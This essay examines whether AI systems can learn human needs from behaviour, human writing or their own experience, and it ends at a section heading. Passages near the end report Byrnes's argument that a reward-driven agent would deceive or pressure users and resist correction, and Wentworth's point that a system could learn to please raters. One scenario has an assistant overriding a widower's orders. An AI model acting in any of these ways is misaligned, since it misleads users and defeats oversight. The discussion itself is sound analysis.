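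The sign-flipped pair works in the same way but starts from the true account. Suppose the widower loves his daughter and keeps her away because he overestimates how much his grief would upset her. In the reversed account, he wants to hurt her but plans so perversely that he acts exactly as a loving, mistaken father would. An assistant that believed the reversed account would predict his behaviour perfectly but work against everything he cares about.

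### Why simple explanations do not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this rule favours the wrong pairs.

Applying the planner to the reward function gives the widower's policy, so a program for any pair that fits him can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair needs little more than that program. The greedy one, for instance, adds a short instruction to reward whatever the policy does and another to pick the action with the highest reward. All three are therefore among the simplest explanations available. The sign-flipped pair adds only two minus signs to the true one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the widower wants from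 the opposite.

The true pair is probably longer, because it has to separate his wants from his errors. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number in one experiment, changes what people will pay for something. A full account of someone's rationality must include how strongly anchoring affects him, and why it seems to affect people more with chocolate than with wine. Very little of this follows from the policy alone, since people disagree about what counts as an error. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even people within a culture disagree about which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle are rational.

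Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. Proving that the reasonable pair is complex would require first defining "reasonable", which would nearly solve the problem. The other steps depend on using an ordinary programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the true pair. But choosing that language would require already knowing the true pair.

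Other measures of simplicity do no better. The degenerate pairs still count as simple if the measure includes a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of the situations and another in the rest could pass. The sign-flipped pair would also pass, because reversing a planner or a reward function hardly changes its length.

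### How people manage it

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. These assumptions, which the two call normative, concern which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. When the widower snaps at his daughter and then apologises, nearly everyone who sees it assumes that the apology reflects his wishes better than the outburst, although nothing in the sounds and movements themselves requires that reading.

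Observers also assume a lot about how people live together. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) begins with a woman who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. Observers conclude that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she preferred it. If two people share their dishes, a simple model explains this by each person's desire to taste several things. Human observers may instead infer how close the two are, because they know that how people share food depends on their relationship. The neighbour uses such knowledge when she notices whose casserole the widower ate and whose he gave away.

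Looking inside a person's head might show what they want when their behaviour doesn't, but only if we could interpret what we found there. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house whose opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. She would make the same move whether she wanted to win the hand or lose it. If she were a computer program, an engineer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the engineer would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that, and a brain doesn't come with labelled variables.

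The theorem is about wants, and some needs are easier to detect than wants. A doctor can find that the widower is dehydrated without knowing what he wants. She assumes that dehydration is bad for him, but hardly anyone would dispute that, and any programmer could write it down. Other needs depend more on his aims. If, as Doyal and Gough hold, serious harm means damage to a person's pursuit of the goals he values, an observer who can't identify those goals can't fully identify the harm.

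A later paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), directly concerns judgements of harm. It examines what an observer can infer about an AI system's beliefs, even if the system chooses as well as its beliefs allow and is right about the effects of its decisions where it was trained. In one example, a medical AI knows how two treatments work in its usual patients, and its behaviour fits two different internal models of the disease. If patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the first treatment is better under one model and the second is better under the other. Observing the system narrows the range of beliefs it may hold, but in this case an observer cannot rule out either choice.

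Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a system regards its own decisions as harmful or fair. The proof requires that a causal model can describe what the system does, but it doesn't depend on how the system thinks, so a similar limit should hold for a person whose behaviour can be described that way. Judging harm or need depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, which a record of behaviour never includes. An observer who watches the widower spend a month alone can't tell from his behaviour how he thinks he would have fared with visitors.

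### Acting on a simplified picture

People act on their understanding of a situation, which may be wrong or incomplete. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of someone waiting to cross a road who stands in the bicycle lane because he doesn't know what it is. An observer who assumed he knew would have to conclude that he wanted to be hit by a bicycle. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns of the same error in traffic data. If a model omits what travellers know and which options they have, the reward function it learns can mistake the effects of those factors for preferences. For example, it can treat people who drive because they don't know about a tram line as people who prefer driving.

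Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. People leave out details because attention is limited, and they then plan sensibly within the picture that remains. An observer should therefore infer the wants and the picture together. If *ζ* is the path that the person took, *R* the reward function and *T*′ the person's picture of how the situation works, then

*P*(*R*, *T*′ | *ζ*) = *P*(*ζ* | *R*, *T*′) × *P*(*R*, *T*′) / *P*(*ζ*)

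A combination of wants and picture becomes more likely the better it predicts the path and the more plausible it was beforehand. The standard method uses the same rule but replaces *T*′ with *T*, how the situation really works.

Their main example is about Alice, who is looking for coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place where she has to queue and overpay. Suppose that an observer sees her on three mornings in three parts of town, each with one family bakery and one fast-food place. On the first morning the bakery is in plain view and she goes there. On the other two it is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through a building that happens to be unlocked, and she goes to the fast-food place. Assume that the observer starts with no idea which she prefers, and that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

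An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked buildings will calculate that the chance of these three choices is about 0.002 (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05) if she prefers the bakery and about 0.045 (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95) if she prefers fast food. The observer therefore gives only a 5% probability to her true preference, the bakery.

A second observer thinks she is equally likely to know or not know the way in. If she doesn't know it, she will go to the fast-food place on the last two mornings whatever she prefers, so only her first choice is evidence of her taste. The probability of the three choices is then 0.95 if she prefers the bakery and 0.05 if she prefers fast food. Considering both possibilities, this observer concludes that there is about a 91% chance that she prefers the bakery and about a 95% chance that she doesn't know the way in.

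The answer depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who initially saw only a 1% chance that Alice didn't know would end up giving the bakery 21%, and would still be wrong. The observer can't get that starting figure from her three walks. It has to come from ordinary background knowledge about how often people try the doors of unfamiliar buildings.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much a machine can lose by ignoring construals:

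loss ≤ *γ* × *R*max / (1 − *γ*)² × *d*(*T*, *T*′)

The loss is the difference in performance, on the real task, between a machine that allows for the person's picture of reality and one that assumes the person sees everything. *R*max is the largest reward at stake. The last term is the largest gap between the person's picture and reality. The limit grows quickly with *γ*, the weight given to the future. The first part of the formula multiplies the largest reward by 90 when *γ* is 0.9, and by 9,900 when *γ* is 0.99. Because this is an upper limit, the usual loss may be smaller.

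To see whether such errors occur, Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through mazes made of blue blocks, each three squares by three. Some blocks had light blue squares, called "notches", that a walker could pass through, like the unlocked buildings. Some walkers knew this, while others treated every block as solid. Each walker preferred either a pink or a yellow goal and crossed three mazes. The standard program did well when the walkers understood notches. It failed with the walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches. That walker reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes, and the program concluded with confidence that the walker preferred yellow. A program that inferred the walker's wants and construal together identified the preference for pink.

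One hundred people then watched replays of the same paths and answered the same questions. When the walker understood notches, 99% correctly identified a preference for pink and 98% a preference for yellow. When the walker didn't understand them, 98% correctly identified a preference for yellow, but only 70% identified one for pink. The average human answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's answers and at 0.757 with the standard program's.

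The result is suggestive, but the correlations compare only four scenarios. The instructions also gave participants the two assumptions that the puzzle required, that walkers might overlook the notches and that they would always choose their favourite colour if they thought they could reach it. Even so, 30% got the hardest case wrong. The joint program had the same help, because the researchers had specified which feature a walker might miss. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless such features. Still, the program identified the walker's preference without ever having overlooked a shortcut itself, which counts against the idea that an observer must simulate another person's ignorance to allow for it.

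Later work tries to infer what a person ignores instead of assuming it is already known. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to ignore ice, traffic cones or parked cars to different degrees, then tried to infer these tendencies from their routes. A tendency to ignore cones, which carried only a small penalty, was fairly easy to detect. A tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to detect, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers mostly watched for them anyway. The blind spots that could do the most harm may therefore be the hardest to detect from behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to recorded street scenes, but again with artificial drivers.

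### When the concepts differ

Alice and the observer agree about what a door is. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue more broadly that observers and the people they observe may divide up the world differently, and that they can't share values until they share concepts. Quine's linguist can't settle what "gavagai" means because several accounts fit everything he could see. The observer with a perfect record of the widower's behaviour has much the same problem.

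The child who judges juice by its height in the glass shows how a difference in concepts affects judgements of value. Suppose she wants to share fairly with her brother, so she fills a wide glass and a narrow one to the same level and takes the wide one, which holds more. An adult who assumed that she understood volume would call her greedy, though she, like the adult, believes in equal portions and tried to pour them. If told to be fair, she would pour the same way again.

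Scientists have had the same difficulty. Followers of Aristotle studied "motion" as changes in a thing's qualities, while followers of Newton studied it as the movement of projectiles. Rane and colleagues argue that a physicist from each group would struggle to agree on which questions deserved study. Most people avoid this problem because they share experiences. A machine lacks those experiences, so Rane and colleagues want it to meet a stricter test than people apply to one another.

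Rane and colleagues propose remedies that are less demanding than a human childhood. People repair misunderstandings by talking, as when someone explains that she means a green apple, and machines could learn to do this too. The researchers also praise PaLM-E, a robot system that starts with a language model and then adds information from sight and movement. A child learns in roughly the reverse order, handling and eating apples before she can talk about them. The researchers' case for shared concepts therefore allows for machines that acquire those concepts in a very unusual way.

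### Where the assumptions can come from

These proofs don't depend on how an observer acquires its assumptions. The neighbour may have got hers from evolution or from her parents, but the mathematics would be the same if a programmer had typed them in. The theorems therefore show that some human input is necessary, but not whether a human upbringing is. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair", and hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would let a machine infer the rest from data.

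One assumption, that people don't systematically act against their own wants, rules out both the anti-greedy pair and the sign-flipped one. Economists routinely rely on such assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players in which researchers assume that a server wants to win the game, then use where the players serve to infer what they believe about their chances. An observer who already knew the players' beliefs could similarly infer their aim.

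Stated assumptions can be wrong, though, and the data may not expose the error. Rawat and Rust point out that a model with a mistaken assumption about rewards can match every observed choice and still predict badly when conditions change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fully accurate account of how wants lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology, so every practical model will contain errors. The important question is how much harm a small error does. In experiments they cite, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about rewards, but better models reduced those errors. They also cite an attempt to learn the model of behaviour from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties.

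People can also help a machine understand them by acting to teach it, instead of doing their own part of a task as efficiently as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game in which a person and a robot are both scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows, so she has a reason to teach the robot. In their example, the person can make two office supplies, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she does what is best for her own work, she makes two paperclips. A robot that started out thinking every preference equally likely will infer that she favours paperclips, probably by a wide margin, and will make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each,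 worth 50 to her.

A person could also tell the robot what they want. Under the theorem, this doesn't solve the problem, because speech is behaviour too, and a suitably perverse planner can connect any statement with any aim. The robot must first assume that people usually mean what they say about their wishes. Once it does, the widower can correct many of its errors in a sentence, including errors about what he knows and what he means by "visitors". He can't correct it so easily when he is mistaken about his own needs.

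Two papers suggest that the list of assumptions can be short. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex. People value many things only because they lead to others. A machine that knows someone wants to avoid the flu, and that vaccination prevents it, can infer that she has a reason to be vaccinated. Similarly, people can tell that others would want to prevent a disaster nobody has mentioned. Such inferences help with needs, which are often means of avoiding some familiar harm, but they assume that people's values follow from one another in a fairly rational way. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a program that proposes its own model of which beliefs, goals and other mental states matter in a situation, and adjusts the model before drawing conclusions. Its designers still had to supply the general idea that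 mental states cause behaviour.

Work from 2026 still depends on assumptions of this kind. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents who respond to one another and assumes that some of them play almost optimally. It looks for a reward function that would lead to nearly the same strategic behaviour, rather than the exact one, but finds that observing a single fixed pair of strategies can be insufficient even for this.

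Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop the assumption that the person already knows how to get what he wants. Their example is a viewer who samples many kinds of film before finding that he likes thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, it can learn which option is best for him by predicting that he will repeat his last choice. But it can't reliably learn how much better that option is than the others. To learn the strength of his preferences, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need the stronger assumption that his choices come to follow the formula for random slips as his estimates improve.

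The widower is a learner in this sense, since he has lived alone for only three weeks. An assistant might eventually learn from his habits that he likes to spend Sunday evenings on the phone with his sister. To tell whether he needs those calls, it would also have to know whether losing them would slightly disappoint him or seriously harm him, but his choice to call her would look the same in either case.

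## The view that a machine can learn about people in its own way

No observer, human or machine, can infer the widower's needs from his behaviour without making some assumptions, but that doesn't mean the observer must have grown up as a person. People learn about trees and storms without having been either, and humans are part of the same world. A machine that builds its knowledge from its own data, goals and experience may form concepts that no person would have chosen for it. Those who think such knowledge can be enough argue that the machine would still have to keep track of what matters to people in order to predict them well.

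### Concepts that the world makes useful

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has developed this argument as the natural abstraction hypothesis. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would form because the world makes it useful. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he claims that the physical world offers many such concepts, that people mostly think in them, and that they come from information that remains relevant at a distance.

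Wentworth's example is a water bottle. It contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. The exact motion of one molecule affects its neighbours, but then the random motion of everything else drowns it out. Wentworth has proved a version of this for any world in which things directly affect only what is near them. In such a world, the only information that still matters over long distances is what gets passed along almost perfectly intact. A mind that can't follow every particle but wants to predict things further away will do well to keep the same few facts about the bottle as everyone else.

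Wentworth also uses the hypothesis to explain how babies learn words. Suppose a picture consists of a million dots, each black or white. There are 2 to the power of a million possible pictures, and a rule for the word "apple" must classify each one as an apple or not. Each labelled example can rule out about half of the remaining rules, so a learner with no other guidance would need about 2 to the power of a million examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have some idea of which groupings are likely to have a name. Natural abstractions would explain where they get that idea.

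Good performance doesn't guarantee natural concepts, however. Wentworth points out that a system could scramble its input, work on the scrambled version, and unscramble the result. It would behave perfectly even though its internal workings looked like noise. He expects training to favour natural concepts anyway, because they keep working when the data change a little. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, mentioned related evidence that neural networks take longer to memorise random pictures with random labels than to learn to classify real ones.

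### From trees to human values

Wentworth had applied the idea to human values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He begins with a computer model that simulates every molecule in a person's body. It could predict everything the person does, so it must contain his values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect predictor of the widower has the same problem, and Wentworth agrees that predictive power alone is not enough to identify a person's values.

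Wentworth is hopeful because real networks are far too small to simulate molecules, so they have to summarise. Networks trained only to predict often contain a simple pattern for "tree", sometimes the activity of a single unit. Trees are a complicated product of evolution, and so are human values, so he doubts that values are too messy for a network to summarise in the same way. He thinks people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal pattern for human values.

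Wentworth was much less hopeful that a system would act on that pattern. Developers would have to train it further on data about what people want, and such data are only a stand-in for people's values. The system might learn to produce whatever the raters approve, including what they approve by mistake. If the ratings were too noisy to show how the raters go wrong, but good enough to suggest what they care about, the system might instead use the model of human values it already had. Wentworth wasn't sure that any data could meet both conditions. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20% for this stage, about 10% for the whole path, and perhaps half that in the long run.

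Only the 70% is about understanding. The other figures are about whether the machine will use what it understands on anyone's behalf.

Wentworth later said that the post had explained his claim badly. He believes that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, and he raised his estimate for that to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions, though even they may be natural only where most minds are human.

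The correction matters because a concept can be natural in more than one way. Any civilisation would probably think of a sphere, but hardly any would think of the outline of a human body on its own. Anyone who spent time among people, though, would soon have a shorthand for that outline. The concept of human values is probably more like the outline. By Wentworth's later account, an assistant that lives with the widower should form concepts of his daughter, a visit, sleep and a promise. It might have no neat summary of how he weighs peace against company, and two neighbours might not agree on one either. Needs may be easier than values in this respect, because the items on Gough's list of universal needs are mostly things people care about.

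### Whether good solutions converge

Another argument for shared concepts starts from the learner's task. In *Concept Safety* (2015), Kaj Sotala suggested that there might be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task. If so, people and machines could arrive at similar concepts by very different methods. Jacob Cannell, commenting on the post, made a stronger claim. He argued that for a fixed goal, fixed limits on computing and fixed data, there is only one best solution, apart from different ways of encoding it. Nobody finds the exact best solution to a hard problem, but the closer learners get to it, the less they can differ.

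Sotala replied that the argument applies to people only if two further conditions hold. The same organisation must be best for both living cells and digital computers, and the human brain must have come close to it. He doubted that the first condition was literally true, and he thought the second depends on the task. People combine sight and touch in an almost statistically optimal way, but evolution has had little time to prepare the brain for abstract mathematics.

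Cannell answered with evidence from vision. The first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex breaks an image into small patches of stripes at different angles, and most artificial vision systems learn to do much the same when trained on natural images. He also thought the cortex starts out with largely random connections and uses one general method to learn everything from sight to physics, so evolution would not have needed to prepare it for each subject. Sotala accepted much of this, but thought people also have a specialised capacity for understanding one another, which autism can impair. Cannell believed general learning could produce that capacity too.

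Their disagreement about social understanding bears most on the widower. Any learner can find edges and stripes in an image, but if evolution gave people special mechanisms for reading each other, a machine with the same data might still be solving a different problem. Another commenter noted that Cannell's conclusion assumes a fixed goal, and that nobody knows how to write down the goals that shaped human concepts. The boat-racing program, for example, had the same course as any human player but a different goal. Cannell also slightly overstates the mathematics, since a problem can have several equally good solutions that aren't equivalent. Later experiments have measured how far trained networks converge.

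### What hens need

People have already had to learn the needs of creatures very unlike themselves. In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described how farmers crowded laying hens into battery cages. Ian Duncan recounts that the public outcry led the British government to set up a committee under Rogers Brambell, which reported in 1965. The committee condemned cage floors of fine hexagonal wire and recommended a heavier mesh. When Hughes and Black let hens choose between the floors in 1973, the hens preferred the fine wire, although a person who imagined standing on it barefoot would probably have agreed with the committee.

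Some African buffalo gave people a similar surprise in 1964. Rescuers had captured them in a part of Kenya where they could no longer live, and kept them in pens before releasing them into Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo came back and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the park director's office.

Experimenters can find out what an animal wants without knowing what it is like to be that animal. In a preference test, they offer it a choice and record what it picks. In a demand test, they make it work harder and harder for the same reward, for example by pressing a lever more times. If it keeps working as the effort increases, it wants the reward badly.

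Preference tests are useful, but their results need careful interpretation because an animal's previous housing and hunger can change what it chooses. Marian Dawkins, in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), found no preference between a commercial battery cage and a large pen when hens could move freely between them. When they had to choose between a cage and an outside run, they clearly preferred the run, but where they had lived before strongly affected the choice. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes hens that normally chose a cage with litter and no food over a wire-floored cage with food, but chose the wire-floored cage if they hadn't been fed.

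Researchers can also get conflicting results. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, reported that to reach litter, hens would enter cages so small they could hardly turn round. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, trained hens to work for what they wanted and found that they gave litter a low priority compared with more space. LayWel, a European research project on laying hens, concluded that hens seem to have an instinctive need to build a nest for about 20 minutes before laying. It could not determine how much they value dust bathing, partly because this depends on how they grew up.

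Even animals' choices don't directly reveal their needs. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that animals do not always choose what is best for their health, and that they may prefer something yet not suffer without it. Welfare scientists therefore also look at injuries, disease and signs of stress. They assume that these are bad for the animal, which is a normative assumption but easy to accept.

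An assistant could learn how much the widower's Sunday calls to his sister matter to him from how much difficulty he will put up with to make them. It wouldn't have to make the calls harder, because ordinary life will do that. If he still rings her when he has a cold and the line is bad, the calls probably mean more to him than if he gives up at the first difficulty. But a man who depends on sleeping pills will also go to great trouble to get them, and a man in deep grief may make no effort for anything, including what he needs most. The assistant would have to know about dependence and grief before it could interpret the widower's effort.

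The hen experiments are the best evidence so far that an observer can learn another creature's needs without sharing its life. But the scientists had bodies that feel pain, hunger and fear, which helped them know what was worth testing, so the experiments don't show that a completely alien observer could do the same. Their findings were also fairly coarse. A hen's needs for flooring, a nest and living space are easier to test than the widower's feelings about the man who sells him his newspaper.

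### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that machines get most of their knowledge in their own way. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. They argue that the strongest systems will soon have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and science, and that a machine that only imitates people can't discover what people don't know. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

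The agents Silver and Sutton have in mind would learn continuously over months or years, act in the world as well as talk, and reason in whatever way works best, which need not resemble human thought. Their rewards would come from what happens after they act. At present, an expert often judges a system's advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton would rather have a cake recipe judged by someone who has eaten the cake than by an expert who has only read the recipe. They also imagine a health assistant that tracks someone's sleep, heart rate and activity, predicts how these would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast, and corrects its predictions afterwards.

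This view is attractive to anyone interested in human needs, because a system that tracks the consequences of its advice will learn more about those needs than one that learns which advice sounds good. Such a system could also correct mistakes that people share. Silver and Sutton say that a machine trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have needed contact with the world to learn better. A machine trained on today's beliefs about grief may repeat errors too. Learning from experience can still include learning from people. Silver and Sutton observe that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience.

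Still, someone has to decide which consequences count. An assistant rewarded for hours of sleep might score well by encouraging the widower to stay in bed. In Silver and Sutton's two-level proposal, the user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines signals from the world into a single reward. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust that network. They hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of independent learning, and that an agent would detect when it was causing distress and change its behaviour. They admit that nothing guarantees this, that people would have fewer chances to step in, and that such agents may be harder to interpret.

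*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a commentary on the proposal, criticizes it for not explaining how the network would choose its signals or which should take priority when two conflict. The widower's case contains such a conflict, because visits might raise his heart rate and disrupt his sleep for a week but do him good over the year.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made a more serious objection in 2025. He argued that if an agent's reward depends on the user's reported satisfaction, a capable agent will try to get those reports, and will deceive or pressure the user if that works better than helping. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward function by trial and error, but an agent that foresaw the correction would have a reason to hide its behaviour or prevent the change. Byrnes thinks people care about one another partly because inborn social drives make other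 people's welfare rewarding. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that has the same effect in a machine.

Byrnes's objection is mainly about motives. He even assumes that the agent would come to understand people rather well, since manipulating the widower requires a good model of him. But the agent would learn most about what makes the widower *say* he is satisfied. The widower may say he is fine because he doesn't want to be a burden, and an agent rewarded for such reports would have little reason to find out whether they were true.

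Both men are now trying to build such agents. *Learning from experience* (2026) says that Silver has left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round reported at around a billion dollars. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* says that Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

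### Alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, expects machines to think in concepts unlike ours. In a passage that Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth thought this explained most of the difference between their views, and gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right about it. If Yudkowsky is right, human words might have no accurate translation into a machine's concepts, or only one too long to be useful. A machine told to look after human beings would then look after whatever fit its closest concept to "human beings", and might replace people with something that needed fewer resources.

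Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more qualified than the quotation suggests. He wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the environment that the AI predicts. He expects human and AI concepts to differ more when they concern what one can do with things, and most when they are what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One of his examples is "easy to understand", since easiness isn't a property of the environment. A machine that never makes an effort might have no such concept and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. Wentworth agrees that many of them are, since people care about whether they are happy or in pain, and about having some control over their future.

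This is close to the simulation argument, but other readers of Wentworth's post pointed out that a concept can depend on human minds and still be something a machine has to learn about. Human behaviour depends on what goes on inside people, so anything that predicts the behaviour well needs some account of those inner workings. One reader said he could in principle learn what an intelligent alien species found easy to understand without using the faculties he uses to examine himself. Another argued that a good predictor would even represent values that people fail to live up to. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in forecasting the mistakes students will make. Similarly, a man who keeps trying to explain what he wants from life would be easier to predict if one knew what he was trying to say.

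Another worry is that many different sets of concepts may be equally useful. Redefining "bird" to exclude ostriches and include the platypus would make most predictions only slightly worse, if at all. People also can't easily tell how many useful concepts they have missed. They lacked the concept of entropy for most of history, though it was useful all along. Even if most of a machine's concepts matched ours, a mismatch in a few important ones could make it hard to trust.

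### Trees and betrayal

The two sides disagree least about concepts like "tree." Trees existed before anyone had a word for them, and a visitor from another planet would probably notice that they form a group. But whether an act is a betrayal depends on what people expected of one another, which depends in turn on their ideas of loyalty and trust. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that human minds determine the concept of betrayal in a way they don't determine the concept of a tree, and that most of the things people value also depend on human minds. If so, a machine might share our simple concepts but lack the ones that matter most.

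Defenders reply that, for a machine that deals with people, human minds are part of the world. A machine that never met people would not need the concept of betrayal, just as nobody would need the concept of a tree on a planet without trees. Wentworth similarly argues that people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but will recognise it at once as a distinct thing when they see it. The concept of betrayal should likewise be useful to a machine that has to predict whether people will keep a promise, forgive a friend or leave a job.

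How much a machine learns about people will depend on how it deals with them. A program that only lends money could manage with the probability that a borrower won't repay. It would be right most of the time and would never need to distinguish a man who cheated his brother from a man who lost his job. An assistant in a widower's home has more to predict. Suppose it lets his daughter in against his orders, and he stops confiding in it. It could learn that opening the door loses his trust. That rule would fit everything it had seen, but wouldn't help it predict how he would react if it telephoned his sister to tell her he isn't eating. An assistant with the concept of betrayal could foresee that the call might also lose his trust. It could also see that he might forgive the call to his sister sooner than the same call to a neighbour.

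## The view that human writings supply the background

A machine could learn what betrayal is without losing the widower's trust. People have written about betrayal for thousands of years, in plays, letters and complaints to advice columnists, and developers train language models on a great deal of this writing. This suggests a middle position, that a machine needs the background knowledge people build up by living together but can learn it from their writings, without a body or a childhood of its own.

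### Words as positions in space

An early sign that this might work came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, or a position in a space with very many dimensions. A program adjusts the numbers until they help it with some task, such as telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, a method Kaj Sotala discussed in his 2015 post on concepts. To accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne", the program has to record that kings are male. It has to record gender for many other words too, and it ends up using roughly the same direction in the space for all of them. In 2013 researchers found that the step from "man" to "woman" also leads from "king" to "queen", though nobody had programmed in the concept of gender.

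Pictures can be placed in the same space too. Researchers trained a program to put pictures of things near the words for them, such as dogs near "dog", but left out pictures of cats. When they showed it cats, it put them roughly where the words for cats were.

Sotala raised an objection to his own example. The embeddings came from human sentences and served to predict human sentences, so they grouped things as people do. Such a system is just "learning the human representation of the world", which is little evidence of what concepts a machine would form by itself. He called this a fair criticism. It weakens the case that all minds converge on the same concepts, which was his subject, but it supports the hope that machines can inherit human knowledge, because it means that the human way of grouping things can be recovered from sentences alone. Sotala suggested that the same might be true of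 feedback. If people tell a machine which of its actions count as leaving a box, their answers reflect their idea of a box, and the machine could learn it from them.

### What it takes to predict a story

Word embeddings capture that kings are male, but not what a particular king believes about his brother. Language models have to capture more because they predict whole documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explain that a model needs a method of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and some account of the characters' minds to continue a story. In their example, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To produce this story, a model has to keep track of what David wants,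 what Linda doesn't know, and what the author is doing with the two characters.

The same pressure applies to things that writers take for granted. Suppose a woman writes to her sister, "I laid two places again last night." She doesn't explain that her husband is dead, that she had laid the table for two for forty years, or that noticing the second plate hurt, but what she writes next depends on all of this. A model that has learned none of it will predict her next sentence badly, and training will change the model until it does better. Dreyfus and Denning were right that nobody can list the background, but on the inheritance view nobody needs to, because it affects what people write about everything else.

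Human writing is also full of the normative assumptions that, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone can't supply. A novelist mentions that a character regretted his outburst, and a columnist assures a reader that her mother means well. A memoirist recalls sending everyone away after a death and later wishing that someone had stayed anyway. The theorem still applies, so a machine must treat some of these sentences as better evidence than others. But the writers largely agree about how to interpret one another, and a model that predicts their writing well has to learn what they agree on. It will also learn their shared errors, and it will learn more about mourners who write memoirs than about those who never write anything. Philosophers also dispute whether words can replace the experience they describe.

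Marks and colleagues argue that when developers then train the model to answer users as an assistant, they mostly select and refine one of the many characters it has already learned to portray. Part of their evidence is that some internal patterns are active when people in the training text are secretive or sarcastic, and strengthening those patterns makes the assistant secretive or sarcastic too. The human concepts therefore survive the later training and still affect what the assistant does. Marks and colleagues warn, though, that inherited patterns may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the inheritance look more complete than it is.

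Models also inherit things that don't apply to them. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, promised a customer to deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

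### How much strangeness is safe

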